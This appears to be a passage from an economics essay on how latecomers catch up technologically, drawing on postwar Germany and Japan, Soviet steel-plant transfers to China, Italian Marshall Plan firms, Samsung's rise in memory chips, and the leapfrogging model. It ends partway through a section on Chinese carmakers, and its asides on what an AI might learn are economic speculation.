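The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Gilchrist and Williams point out that official capital statistics mostly miss improvements in the quality of machines. Growth from better machines therefore appears as growth in efficiency, and Eichengreen and Ritschl would have counted it as part of the recovery. Their calculation shows that a larger quantity of capital can't explain the boom, but it can't separate the effects of restored supply chains from those of modern equipment.

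The dates help to separate recovery from growth through borrowed technology. Labour productivity in West Germany fell from 46% of the American level in 1938 to 30% in 1950 and regained its prewar position only around 1960. Growth up to then could have been recovery. After that, West Germany and Japan were gaining on the United States in ways they never had before the war. Recovery can't explain those gains, and borrowed technology is a more likely explanation.

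### Losing scientists and losing laboratories

West Germany and Japan each lost both people and equipment, so neither is a clean test of which matters more. German universities are a better test, because some departments lost many people while others lost mainly buildings. The Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, and Allied bombs later destroyed facilities. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the departments' later research output.

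A 10% loss of scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while a 10% loss of facilities reduced it by 0.05, a quarter as much. The damage from bombing had faded by 1961, according to Waldinger's 2012 version of the study, but departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, when the data end.

Star scientists mattered most. They attracted other successful researchers, and departments that lost them made weaker appointments afterward. This helped make the loss last for decades, and replacing people one at a time did not restore the group.

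Research in the 1930s and 1940s used cheaper equipment than much of today's research does, and a chip factory would probably suffer more from losing its machines than a university department did. The departments also didn't have to sell their research to pay for rebuilding their laboratories. Waldinger's results support the idea that equipment is easier to replace than expertise, but they don't measure the cost of replacing equipment. An AI that could copy itself wouldn't lose its expertise as these departments did, but it could still lack the tacit knowledge of an established research group, which the study suggests even well-known universities found hard to rebuild.

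### What else the two countries had

West Germany also had working institutions, so firms didn't have to work out new rules for hiring, lending or settling disputes while they were rebuilding. Eichengreen and Ritschl found more continuity than change. The apprenticeship system survived, collective bargaining returned quickly, and many of the people who had organised the war economy ran big companies in the 1950s. Even the market reforms of 1948, which West Germans credited to the economist Ludwig Erhard, drew on plans from the early 1940s. This continuity contrasts with the economist Mancur Olson's earlier argument that defeat helped the country by breaking up interest groups that were holding back growth.

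Debt relief also helped West Germany. The currency reform of 1948 and the London Agreement of 1953 wrote down much of its debt, and its public debt stayed below 25% of national income until the 1970s, whereas Britain's started the period at 175%. West Germany therefore spent less of its budget on interest and could build up foreign currency reserves.

Historians disagree about how much the Marshall Plan, America's aid programme for Western Europe, contributed. The West German government invested Marshall Plan money in coal, steel, electricity and transport, some of which private investors had been reluctant to fund. A survey article on VoxEU, an economics website, puts more weight on the aid's conditions than on its size. Governments that accepted the aid had to open up trade and lift wartime controls. The plan also marked a change in Allied policy, which had held back German industry until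 1947. In a later book, Vonyó traced the revival to the larger industrial base and workforce left by the war, and gave the plan and the liberal reforms less credit.

West Germany could buy modern machines and sell to large foreign markets because the incumbents, its former enemies, chose to let it recover when they had the power to hold it back. Japan regained its independence in 1952 and also gained access to American technology. Both countries paid for most of their new capital themselves, though many of the designs came from abroad. Neither relied much on foreign loans after the first years, since trade was roughly in balance over the 1950s and 1960s.

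East Germany had fewer of these advantages. Soviet forces dismantled many of its plants, but Eichengreen and Ritschl's figures put its industrial capital in 1950 slightly above the 1936 level. However, the border cut its specialised factories off from their main suppliers and largest market, and skilled workers and thousands of firms left for the West. The VoxEU article attributes East Germany's poor performance in the first years after the war more to these losses than to communism. The comparison is imperfect because East Germany lost know-how as well as markets, but its factories and remaining workers were not enough for a strong recovery in those years.

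West Germany and Japan are also unusual among countries recovering from war. In *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery*, an International Monetary Fund study, Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) examined 158 conflicts that ended between 1946 and 2024. They found slow recoveries in which employment grew first while capital and productivity stayed low, rather than the investment boom that the standard growth model predicts. Where fighting resumed, output did not recover at all. Among individual firms, exporters and those with healthy finances hired more people and became more productive, while those that struggled to raise money remained short of capital.

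## Soviet factories in China: machines with and without training

Unlike West Germany and Japan, which had lost machines but still had people who could run them, China in the 1950s could buy modern machines from the Soviet Union but was short of people trained to use them. As late as 1957, fewer than 35% of the engineers and technicians in its factories had any education beyond technical middle school. Soviet experts trained the staff of some new steel plants to use the equipment, while the staff of others got no training. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) followed both kinds of plant for forty years.

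### The 156 Projects

China and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of alliance in February 1950. Over the next seven years they agreed to build a set of industrial complexes known as the 156 Projects, though the final number was 139, mostly in heavy industry. The projects were worth $80 billion in 2020 prices, or about 45% of China's GDP in 1949. Little of this was aid. The Soviet Union made no grants and charged world market prices for the machinery. It lent China $2.9 billion, a tenth of what China had asked for.

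Each project was a cluster of plants modelled on Soviet originals. The Soviet Union promised machinery, equipment and blueprints. Those for steel were among the best in the world, and China received some of the blast furnaces before certain Soviet factories did.

It also promised training from experts, who were to stay three years on average. Engineers took classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry and heard lectures on planning and organisation. Supervisors learned to schedule work, keep quality statistics and manage workers, and technicians learned to operate the new machines. According to Soviet records, about 5,000 technical staff worked in China between 1952 and 1959.

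The economist Barry Naughton, whom Giorcelli and Li cite, judged that China's industrial technology was a century behind that of the developed countries in 1949 and comparable to it ten years later. His judgment describes the equipment, not how well people used it.

### How the split created three groups

Deliveries were almost always late. Soviet records list 115 accidents to equipment meant for the steel plants: 48 fires, 30 floods and 37 train derailments. Experts were late for 87% of their planned trips. Some had to wait for a replacement machine to learn on, some had emergencies at their own factories, and some had translators who needed more time to learn Chinese. Meanwhile, the Chinese plants started production with old domestic equipment.

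In July 1960, after a long political quarrel, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. Of the 304 steel plants, 98 had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines and 115 had received neither. Economists call this a natural experiment because events outside the plants' control determined which group each plant fell into, much as drawing lots would.

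Three of the plants were modeled on the same Soviet steelworks, in Volgograd. Baotou got both a blast furnace and Soviet trainers. Tangshan got a furnace, but the Soviet experts had to go home before they reached the plant. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan, and the replacement never came. Gardner Clark, a specialist on the Soviet and Chinese steel industries, visited in the early 1960s and found high-quality steel and systematic quality control at Baotou. At Tangshan, workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of steel. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

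The comparison is fair only if the three groups started out alike. Giorcelli and Li compared the plants' planned delivery dates, distance to coal, output, productivity, number of engineers and the value of the equipment they expected (on average $189 million, $190 million and $193 million). They found no differences larger than chance could explain. They also found no sign that the government later favoured one group with extra materials, loans or better-connected officials. The estimates hardly changed when they used only the differences in transfers that accidents and delays could explain.

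Output also followed the same path in all three groups for five years before the transfers, but this check is less convincing. The average steel project began only about two years before its machines were due, so it is unclear how many plants had five years of output to compare. The same study lists average output as about 600 million tons per plant. The units must be wrong, because no country except China makes that much in a year, but this would not affect comparisons in percentages.

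Plant managers in a planned economy also had reasons to exaggerate. But the figures come from internal industry reports, which the government used for its own planning, and they matched the daily records of 98 plants to within 1%.

### Forty years of output

The estimates of Giorcelli and Li for steel output, converted to percentages, are:

| Years after the transfer | Machines only, compared with neither | Machines and training, compared with machines only |
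|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4% | +8% |
| 7 | +12% | +8% |
| 10 | +11% | +10% |
| 20 | +6% | +19% |
| 30 | +1% | +34% |
| 40 | +1% | +49% |

In the first column, the figures for year 2 and for year 20 onwards are small enough to be due to chance. Machines alone made little difference at first, probably because the staff struggled to operate them. The advantage then grew until year six or seven, declined slowly until about year 16 and faded quickly after that.

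Plants that received training along with machines did not use more workers, coke or iron than plants that received only machines, so their productivity rose nearly as much as their output. After 40 years, their productivity was 46% higher.

A 49% lead after 40 years amounts to extra growth of about 1% a year. That is a large gain for a steelworks, but slow for closing a big gap. By the closing-time formula, a latecomer growing one percentage point faster than the incumbent needs 230 years to close a tenfold gap. However, the study compares Chinese plants with one another, so it does not measure how quickly they caught up with the best foreign plants.

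The pattern was similar outside steel. Across all 139 projects, value added was 42% higher in firms with training than in machines-only firms in 1985, and 52% higher between 1998 and 2013. This evidence is weaker because there are no figures from before the transfers for comparison.

### Replacing the borrowed machines

Some of the training improved daily operations. Soviet experts introduced a sampling method that cut the time to test hot metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while they were still making it. They also taught workers to inspect the machines before handing them over to the next shift. After 20 years, trained plants made 23% more high-grade crude steel than machines-only plants, scrapped 16% less, and had less returned by customers.

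Running the equipment better can explain an 8% lead after two years, but it doesn't easily explain one that kept growing for decades. By the late 1960s the Soviet equipment was out of date. Steelmakers elsewhere were adopting the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon, and continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs and bars ready for rolling. A Western embargo forced China to rely almost entirely on its own resources for both technologies.

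The trained plants developed the new equipment themselves. Twenty years after the transfers, they were 65 percentage points more likely than machines-only plants to use the oxygen process and 78 points more likely to use continuous casting. The machines-only plants were no more likely to use either technology than plants that had received nothing.

Money was probably not the main obstacle. The two upgrades together cost about 70 million yuan, or roughly six years of the profits an average plant could keep, and all three groups kept similar shares of their profits. The trained plants had more people with the necessary skills. Soviet experts had helped them set up research laboratories, and they went on to hire more engineers and run their own technical schools. These schools became especially valuable during the Cultural Revolution, when most advanced education in China stopped. *Making Mao's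 Steelworks*, a history of industry in Manchuria, describes a similar sequence at the Anshan steelworks, whose staff learned Soviet methods, adapted them to Chinese conditions and then helped other state firms.

Foreign machines give a latecomer a temporary advantage. Once they become obsolete, it has to import new ones unless it has learned to build them. After 1978, Chinese plants could import Western machinery, so those that had received no Soviet help could buy the same equipment as those that had received only Soviet machines. Plants that had received both machines and training bought less foreign machinery to replace their own and more to add to it, and they exported 34% more steel to the West than the machines-only plants.

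Training also benefited other firms. Suppliers and customers of the machines-only plants produced 10% more than those of plants with no transfers, but were no more productive. Firms linked to trained plants produced a further 20% more and were 19% more productive, perhaps because the trained plants ran courses for them. However, a separate study by Stephan Heblich and colleagues found that counties with these projects had lost their 1980s lead over similar counties by 2010, because they had specialised too narrowly.

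The embargo and the planned economy limit how far these results apply elsewhere. No steel plant in the study closed in 40 years, and managers worked mainly to meet output targets. In an open market, a plant that received no training might have hired foreign engineers, bought newer machines, or gone bankrupt.

### Italian firms and American methods

The Chinese study has no group of plants that received training but no machines, so it can't show the effect of know-how without new capital. A study of Italian firms, which operated in a market economy, includes such a group.

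From 1952 to 1958 the American government's Productivity Program, part of the Marshall Plan, took European managers on tours of American factories and offered cheap loans to buy American machines. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, used a sudden budget cut to separate the effects of the tours from those of the machines. Italian manufacturers with 10 to 250 employees in five regions could apply for a tour, machines or both, and 3,624 of the 6,065 eligible firms did. In December 1951, as the Korean War took up more money, the United States reduced the programme to one province in each region. Giorcelli compared firms in those five provinces with firms elsewhere that had applied for the same help.

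*How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, her own summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that firms that had sent managers to America had a 90% chance of surviving for 15 years, compared with 68% for firms that had missed out. Productivity at the participating firms rose by 15% within a year and by 49% over 15 years. More than 90% of them adopted the American practices, such as regular maintenance and tracking orders, within three years and still used them 15 years later. Know-how also helped these firms attract capital, because their better results made it easier to get credit, which they used to buy more machines and buildings.

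In firms that received only machines, productivity rose for about ten years and then levelled off. According to the summary, these firms ended up no better off than firms without the machines, but a gain that levels off has not necessarily disappeared. Most of the gain went to firms that were already productive, which suggests that the others lacked the absorptive capacity to use the machines well. Firms that received both training and machines gained more than the sum of the two separate effects.

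Unlike in China, the new methods hardly spread to other firms. Fifteen years later, 88% of the managers who had travelled still worked for the same company. Their employers had no reason to teach competitors, while China's state-owned plants had less to lose by sharing the methods.

These results compare Italian firms with one another. Giorcelli (2023), in *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US*, compared the firms that had sent managers with their American hosts, which were 52% more productive at the start. Productivity then grew 7.8% more in the Italian firms than in the American ones. The study describes this figure both as growth over ten years and as a yearly rate. A yearly rate would have closed the gap in less than six years, while a ten-year total would have closed less than a fifth of it. The ten-year total fits the method better, because the study compares average productivity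 before and after the programme.

### What an AI could have read

An AI could have learned much of what this training taught from documents. The Soviet classes in science and statistics covered material that people can write down. After each American tour, the visitors wrote a technical report with plant layouts, blueprints, process diagrams and figures on machine stoppages. An AI could study all of this without waiting for a translator.

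The Chinese results probably overstate how much a lack of experience would hold back an AI that has read everything available. The machines-only plants had received blueprints, but they missed the classes as well as the practice, and the departing experts took their technical materials with them. The study does not show how much of the 49% gap came from missing documents and how much from missing experience.

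Experience mattered for people. The Soviet experts had to practise on the new furnaces before they could teach anyone else, and American experts kept visiting the Italian firms for up to three years, even though the written reports already existed. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) notes that written instructions are never complete. Chinese instructors later taught in the same hands-on way. *Learning by Heart* (2021), an article about the TAZARA railway that China helped build in East Africa between 1968 and 1976, describes them taking equipment apart and asking their students to put it back together.

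*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises two opposing positions on whether language models can acquire tacit knowledge. Budding argues that they can acquire one kind of it, organised internal structure that reliably guides what they do. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to judge which papers to take seriously by talking in small groups of experts, which the models can't currently join.

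Running a furnace also depends on sight and touch, which neither argument addresses. An AI would probably need sensors, robots and time in a working plant, so it would need the owner's permission. Even the American hosts, who had agreed to teach, sometimes kept their latest developments from visitors.

Once an AI had learned to run a furnace, its developers could copy that skill to every similar furnace. This would have been a great advantage in the 156 Projects, which were always short of experts. But Soviet experts were hard to send to other plants because they had trained on particular machines, and an AI might also need fresh practice on each new design.

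In China, the trained plants were only 8% ahead after two years, when the difference was mostly in how well people ran the same machines. Most of the eventual 49% lead came later, as these plants developed new equipment. An AI that was good at engineering but bad at shop-floor work might miss the early gain and still get much of the later one. However, the engineers who developed the new equipment had spent years working with the old machines, and it isn't clear that they could have done it without that experience.

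## Samsung in memory chips: borrowed technology and a conglomerate's resources

Samsung, a family-controlled South Korean conglomerate, could choose where to get its machines and training, whereas China's steel plants had to take what a treaty provided. Samsung began making dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on, in 1983. American and Japanese firms dominated the market then, but by 1992 Samsung was the world's largest DRAM producer.

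### Nine years from entry to the lead

Samsung had been in electronics since 1969 and took over a small chip firm in the 1970s, but it remained largely an assembler, according to Mushkudiani (2000), in *The Korean Semiconductor Industry*. In February 1983 its founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided to invest heavily in memory. Kim (1997), in *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics of the Korean Semiconductor Industry*, describes what followed. Samsung licensed the technology for its first two generations of DRAM chips from Micron, an American firm, and other memory technology from Sharp in Japan. By November 1983 it had a working 64K chip, which stores about 64,000 bits, and in autumn 1984 it began exporting the chips to the United States. Each later generation stored four times as much as the one before.

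Sources disagree about how far behind Samsung was. The shorter lags below come mainly from a blog post, *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009), and the longer ones from *FAB / VOL. II*, an online history of chipmaking.

| Generation | Samsung's first working chip | Shorter estimate of the lag | Longer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1983 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 256K | 1984 | 2 years | 3 years |
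| 1M | 1985 or 1986 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 4M | 1988 | 6 months | 1 year |

Scholarly sources support the first row. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, says Japan developed its 64K chip in 1979. For the 4M chip, a report from ETRI, the state research institute that coordinated a joint project of the Korean chipmakers, gives some support to the longer estimate. ETRI reports finishing the design in February 1989, a year after Japan and the United States. Some of the confusion was deliberate. Kim found that the Korean government, worried about a trade dispute with Washington, persuaded Samsung to wait a year before announcing its 256K chip.

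Samsung caught up with the 16M DRAM generation. Toshiba had a sample in 1989, slightly before Samsung, and Toshiba's was considerably faster, but Samsung became the first company to mass-produce the chip in 1991. It led the world in DRAM in 1992 and in all memory chips in 1993. South Korea did not overtake Japan until 1999.

In the eight years from 1983 to 1991, Samsung therefore made the same progress that took the leaders twelve years, from 1979 to 1991. It advanced about one and a half times as fast as they did, so its lag shrank by half a year each year.

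Its sales grew even faster relative to its rivals'. Kim puts Samsung's share of the world memory market at 1.4% in 1986, 5.6% in 1988 and 10.2% in 1993. The share doubled each year until 1988, then grew by about 12% a year. Over the seven years, Samsung's sales grew roughly 28 percentage points a year faster than the market. At that rate, a hundredfold lead closes in 16 years. By comparison, China's income per head grew 4.6 points a year faster than that of the United States. But a company can grow as fast as Samsung did by drawing money and staff from elsewhere in the economy, which a whole country can't do.

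### Buying technology and being able to use it

Samsung could buy most of what it needed. Korean chipmakers signed 101 licensing agreements between 1983 and 1988, according to *Technological Catching-Up of Korea and Taiwan In the Global Semiconductor Industry* (Song, 2000). In 1989, Korea still imported 97% of its equipment and 90% of its raw materials for chipmaking. Equipment makers also helped train their customers, because a new machine sells better once someone has shown that it works.

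Being an early customer saved money too. Chipmakers cut chips from discs of silicon called wafers, and in the late 1980s they had to decide when to move from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers. Shin reports that, per wafer, an 8-inch plant cost 1.4 times as much as a 6-inch plant and produced 1.8 times as much. Samsung paid only 1.2 times as much because it ordered during a recession, when suppliers gave large discounts to anyone who would try the new machines. Each dollar it invested therefore bought about 50% more output than a dollar spent on a 6-inch plant.

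Samsung's rivals could buy the same machines, so access to them can't explain why Samsung did better. Firms also differ in how well they can use what they buy. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that this is because people learn by connecting new things with what they already know. A firm without related knowledge may not even recognise that an outside idea is valuable.

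A firm's research produces inventions and also keeps the firm able to learn from other people's. What a firm learns this year makes next year's ideas easier to follow, so one that stays out of a fast-moving field for too long may be unable to enter later, or may not notice that it should. Cohen and Levinthal supported this argument with a survey of American research managers, which found that firms spent more on research in response to new scientific opportunities when the knowledge was harder to learn and apply.

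By this argument Samsung should have struggled, because in 1983 wafer processing, the difficult part of the work, made up only 4.3% of Korean chip production. But Samsung hired people who already had the skill. According to Song, it recruited an adviser who had worked at General Electric, IBM and Sharp, and then four other experienced Korean engineers from the United States. It also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, where engineers from IBM, Intel and other chip firms led the development of the 256K chip. Of Samsung's 36 development team leaders in 1989, 14 had worked abroad and another 14 had graduate degrees from the United States but no work experience there.

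Patents give some evidence that such recruits brought useful knowledge. Song traced 28 engineers who had filed patents in the United States and later filed others in Korea or Taiwan. The later patents cited work by the engineers' former employers significantly more often than did a comparison group of patents of the same type and date. The sample is small, and it leaves out everyone whose skill was in running a production line rather than inventing.

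Hyundai entered memory in the same year as Samsung with a similar plan, including a Silicon Valley laboratory, but had no experience in electronics. It began with static memory, a more difficult product, to avoid competing directly with Japan. It switched to DRAM in 1985, using designs from a small American firm, Vitelic. Fewer than 30% of the 256K chips it made from those designs worked. Hyundai learned more by making 256K chips under contract for Texas Instruments, and it first turned a profit in 1988.

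This supports Cohen and Levinthal, although Hyundai also chose its first product and its supplier badly. By 1988 Hyundai had the highest yield (the share of chips that work) of any Korean firm. Its lack of related skill had delayed it by several years and cost it a lot of money, but had not kept it out of the industry.

### Chasing a moving target

Japan's chipmakers had already learned that they had to work on the next generation of chips while still catching up with the current one. When they had nearly matched the American 1K chip, the Americans brought out the 4K, and when they had nearly matched that, the Americans brought out the 16K. In the late 1970s the Japanese firms started working on the 16K and 64K chips at the same time, and they caught up.

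Samsung copied the method by developing the 4M and 16M chips almost in parallel, and later had three generations in development at once. This cost more, but what engineers learned on one chip helped with the next. Samsung also put design and production on one site and had production engineers join the development teams. When a chip failed, its teams investigated several likely causes at once. Choi reports in *Korean Innovation Model, Revisited* that in the early days the teams met at 11 p.m. to review the day's work.

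Parallel development could not remove the risk of choosing the wrong design. By the 16M generation, the memory cells no longer fitted on a flat surface. Engineers could either dig trenches into the silicon or stack the cells upwards, and the leading firms were evenly split. Samsung chose stacking because it expected trenches to make chips harder to shrink. Toshiba and NEC, then the two largest producers, chose trenches, ran into production problems and had to switch. Samsung had a good reason for its choice, but luck probably helped too, since so many experienced firms chose trenches.

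The economist Keun Lee has argued that latecomers do best in industries like this one, where technology turns over quickly. He measures turnover by the age of the patents that new patents cite. If inventors mostly cite recent work, a large stock of old knowledge is of little use, and the incumbent has less of an advantage. Studying American patents, Lee found that Korea and Taiwan moved into fast-changing fields from the mid-1980s and caught up most in those fields, while many other middle-income countries stayed in slower ones. In *Innovation–Development Detours for Latecomers* (2024), he describes Korea's later move into slower fields as a detour, in which a country masters fast-changing technology first and slower technology afterwards.

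Song's figures fit this pattern. Korea received no American semiconductor patents in 1983 and 386 in 1997, while Germany's annual total rose only from 110 to 155. But Korea and Taiwan differed from other middle-income countries in many ways besides their choice of industry, and we can't tell from a few successful economies which difference mattered.

Shin's history also gives reasons to doubt that fast turnover by itself helps latecomers. In steel, where big changes were rare, latecomers could overtake incumbents that were stuck with old plants. In chips, everyone has to rebuild for each generation, so incumbents have less old equipment holding them back. Fast turnover can also hurt a latecomer, as it did Japan when the technology it was trying to match kept changing. Microprocessors changed quickly as well, yet Intel, which made the first one in 1971, still led when Shin wrote in 2015.

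Shin thinks that memory was easier to enter because it needed more capital and less design skill. Customers could switch to another firm's DRAM if it met a few specifications, so a latecomer could compete on price and quality. Entry later became harder, because the number of technical standards rose from about ten for DRAM in the early 1990s to about 330 for one later type, and the leader could influence them and prepare for them early. Samsung also made flash memory on its ageing DRAM lines, so its old capital kept earning money. No rival displaced Samsung for three decades, even as chip generations changed. SK Hynix, formerly Hyundai's chip business, passed it in DRAM revenue in early 2025.

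### Who paid for the losses

Samsung entered the memory chip market at a bad time. The price of a 64K chip fell from about $3 in mid-1984 to $0.30 a year later, as demand weakened and Japanese firms cut prices. In 1984 and 1985, Samsung invested about three times as much in chips as it earned from selling them, and by the end of 1986 it had lost roughly $250 million. The group's telecommunications and electronics businesses funded the chip business through these losses.

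How long the losses lasted is unclear. Shin writes that the memory business lost money for its first seven years. Kim writes that it recovered five years of investment within a year of the boom that began in late 1987. Both can be right only if Shin counts from before 1983. Either way, a company that made only memory would have had trouble surviving.

The government gave little direct help at this stage. A public research institute had advised that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million, an income per head above $10,000 and a home market that could absorb half the output. Korea met none of these conditions. But in the 1970s the state had lent to the big conglomerates at interest rates below inflation, which helped make them rich enough to go against this advice.

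A trade dispute then rescued the Korean firms. American chipmakers had accused Japan of selling DRAM below cost, and in 1986 the two governments signed an agreement that effectively set a minimum price. Japanese firms cut production, and when demand from computer makers recovered, 256K chips became scarce. Samsung's market share grew fastest in these years.

The agreement explains Samsung's survival better than its eventual lead, because Japanese firms gained too. Shin cites estimates that they made an extra $3–4 billion from the higher prices. The Japanese firms put much of their effort into specialised chips, which they expected to be more profitable, while Samsung kept building memory plants. From 1988 to 1991 Samsung invested an average of $396 million a year in DRAM, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the biggest Japanese investor. Samsung was behind in chip technology, but the whole group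 was similar in size to its Japanese rivals, with sales of $21.1 billion in 1987, compared with $23.6 billion for Hitachi and $20.2 billion for Toshiba.

David Teece's article *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) helps explain why such resources mattered. Teece asked why inventors so often lose to imitators. The British company EMI, for example, invented the CT scanner but left the business within eight years, after losing the market to General Electric and others.

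Teece's answer starts with how easily others can copy an invention. If patents and secrecy protect it well, the inventor can take its time and hire a manufacturer. If they don't, rivals appear and the industry soon settles on a standard design. Firms then compete on cost and service, so profits depend on manufacturing, distribution and other complementary assets. An inventor can rent ordinary assets cheaply, but when an asset is specialised and few firms have it, its owner can demand much of the profit or copy the product.

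The American company Intel sold the first successful DRAM chip in 1970 and left the DRAM business in 1985. By then companies could license the designs, different makers' chips were interchangeable, and the profits went to companies with efficient plants and enough money to keep building them. Patent holders still earned some income, and Samsung paid about 4% of its sales in royalties in 1987.

The complementary assets that mattered most were funding that would continue through years of losses and the ability to get a new plant working quickly. Anyone could buy the machines. Samsung had little need for its own shops or devices to sell its chips, since its other businesses bought only 7.5% of them as late as 1995. In 1988, about 70% of Korean chip exports were made to order for other firms, which already had the customers.

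Teece's argument explains Samsung's win over its Japanese rivals less well. Toshiba, Hitachi and NEC also had excellent factories and large groups behind them, and they had better access to customers, but they still lost. Samsung's heavier investment and its choices of wafer size and cell design explain more of its win.

An AI able to do the work of Samsung's recruits could save a latecomer years of hiring and training. But without money to build the plant and cover the early losses, the latecomer could end up like EMI, with a good design that others profit from.

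### Entrants that failed

Several firms with similar ambitions had only some of Samsung's advantages. In Taiwan, Powerchip and ProMOS built large DRAM plants but relied on foreign partners for much of their technology. They had no wealthy parent company to support them through the slump that began in 2007, and both gave up the mainstream DRAM business. Nanya, a third Taiwanese firm, also depended on foreign technology, but it belonged to the Formosa Plastics group, which covered its losses. It survived with a small share of the market.

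Qimonda, which the German chipmaker Infineon spun off in 2006, had its own technology. But it kept using trench cells long after most rivals had adopted stacked ones, and it became insolvent in 2009. Japan's Elpida combined the DRAM businesses of NEC, Hitachi and later Mitsubishi. It had strong engineers, but its founding companies no longer supported it the way Samsung's group had supported its chip business. It went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it in 2013.

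Hyundai's chip business, which absorbed Goldstar's and became Hynix, nearly failed too. It recovered partly by borrowing Samsung's know-how. In 2001 a senior Samsung engineer moved to Hynix and introduced Samsung's production system, which Shin considers crucial to the turnaround.

### China's memory makers

China's two main memory companies were both founded in 2016 and have received heavy state support. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM, and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.

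CXMT began much as Samsung did, with borrowed technology and experienced recruits. It obtained patents and technical documents that had belonged to Qimonda. Some of its borrowing may have been illegal, and South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing production secrets to it. CXMT started selling DDR4, then the standard type of computer memory, in 2019, about six years after Samsung. Its DDR5 chips, the next type, reached shops around the end of 2024, about four years after SK Hynix launched the first DDR5 chips.

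CXMT entered 2026 as the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but it had only about 4% of sales in mid-2025. Samsung was already the largest nine years after deciding to enter the market. CXMT's backers kept it going through losses of more than 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) between 2022 and 2024, so a lack of money doesn't explain the difference. The market has become harder to enter, because three large companies now hold most of it and each new plant costs billions of dollars.

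YMTC caught up faster on technology. In 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights found that YMTC was the first company to sell a flash chip with more than 200 layers of memory cells. Flash makers had recently switched from flat chips to stacked layers, so the incumbents had less of a head start.

Above all, China's firms lack the freedom Samsung had to buy the best machines. In 2018 the United States cut off a third Chinese memory firm, Fujian Jinhua, from American equipment while accusing it of stealing Micron's designs. Its plans for large-scale production collapsed, and an American court acquitted it in 2024, too late to revive them. Since October 2022, American rules have restricted sales to China of equipment for making advanced DRAM and flash, and that December the United States added YMTC to a trade blacklist. Chinese firms can still use older equipment and develop their own, but the most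 advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, are especially hard to replace.

The latest boom has helped CXMT somewhat, much as the 1986 agreement helped Samsung. In late 2025 the three leaders were moving capacity to the specialised memory used with AI chips, and ordinary DRAM became scarce. Prices rose sharply, so CXMT could earn more from its existing plants even where it couldn't buy the newest machines.

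## Electric cars in China and mobile phones in Africa: skipping a generation of technology

A change of technology helped China's flash memory makers catch up, and another helped its carmakers far more. The carmakers trailed foreign rivals in petrol cars for decades, then took the lead in electric ones. In Africa, hundreds of millions of people got mobile phones without having had a landline, but no comparable industrial success followed.

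### Why a leader may not switch

Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, modelled how success with one technology can cause a country to lose its lead in the next. In the model, Britain and the United States have equal numbers of workers and are equally good at producing food, but Britain is better at manufacturing because it has done more of it. Output per manufacturing worker rises with the country's total past output using the same technology, but more slowly as the technology matures. All firms in a country benefit from this experience, but firms in the other country do not.

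People spend a share μ of their income, more than half, on manufactured goods. If Britain makes all the manufactured goods and America grows all the food, British wages are μ/(1 − μ) times American wages. With μ at 75%, they are three times as high. While the technology stays the same, only Britain keeps learning, so its lead widens.

Then a new technology arrives that is better than the old one for equally experienced workers, but nobody has any experience with it. Suppose a British worker can make 100 units with the old technology and 40 with the new. British firms don't switch, because they would lose more than half their output. An American worker would also make 40 units with the new technology but earns a third as much. Measured in American wages, a unit costs 3/100, or 0.03, to make in Britain with the old technology and 1/40, or 0.025, in America with the new, so American firms can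 enter the market.

American firms now learn quickly because the new technology is at the steep early part of its learning curve, while British productivity with the old technology has nearly levelled off. America takes the lead once its workers produce more than British workers do.

British firms keep the old technology even if they foresee this. If all the other firms switched today, the last one would do best to wait until their experience had made the new technology cheaper. Every firm reasons this way, so none switches. Brezis and colleagues noted that a government could make the country better off by paying firms to switch early.

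Leapfrogging in this model has four requirements:

| Requirement | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Wages are much lower in the latecomer | The latecomer can't make the immature technology pay |
| The new technology starts out worse than the old one in experienced hands | The leader adopts it at once |
| Experience with the old technology helps little with the new one | The leader starts ahead in the new technology too |
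| The new technology eventually becomes much better | The latecomer enters the industry but doesn't overtake |

The model contains no machines, so high wages and experience hold the leader back, not old factories. It also does not estimate how long the gap takes to close. It fits some history, such as the Netherlands leaving cotton spinning to the poorer English in the eighteenth century. But it is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. The same article suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States, which did not happen.

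### What the joint ventures transferred

China made only 2,600 passenger cars in 1978. To learn how to make more, the government let foreign carmakers produce in China if they formed joint ventures with state-owned Chinese firms. American Motors set up the first in 1983 and Volkswagen the second in 1984.

*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024) reports that the early ventures transferred little know-how. They mostly assembled imported kits, which let the foreign firms avoid a tariff of around 250%. In 1994 the government banned the kits, required local parts and research centres, and limited foreign ownership to 50%. The ventures' cars were more modern than those China had made before, but Gallagher, in *Foreign Technology in China’s Automobile Industry*, found that their emissions control and fuel efficiency were still well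 behind those of cars in Europe, Japan and America.

Bai and colleagues measured later progress with surveys of new car owners:

| Problems per 100 new cars | 2001–03 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-venture models | 276 | 95 |
| Own models of Chinese firms with a foreign partner | 485 | 123 |
| Models of Chinese firms without a foreign partner | 348 | 133 |

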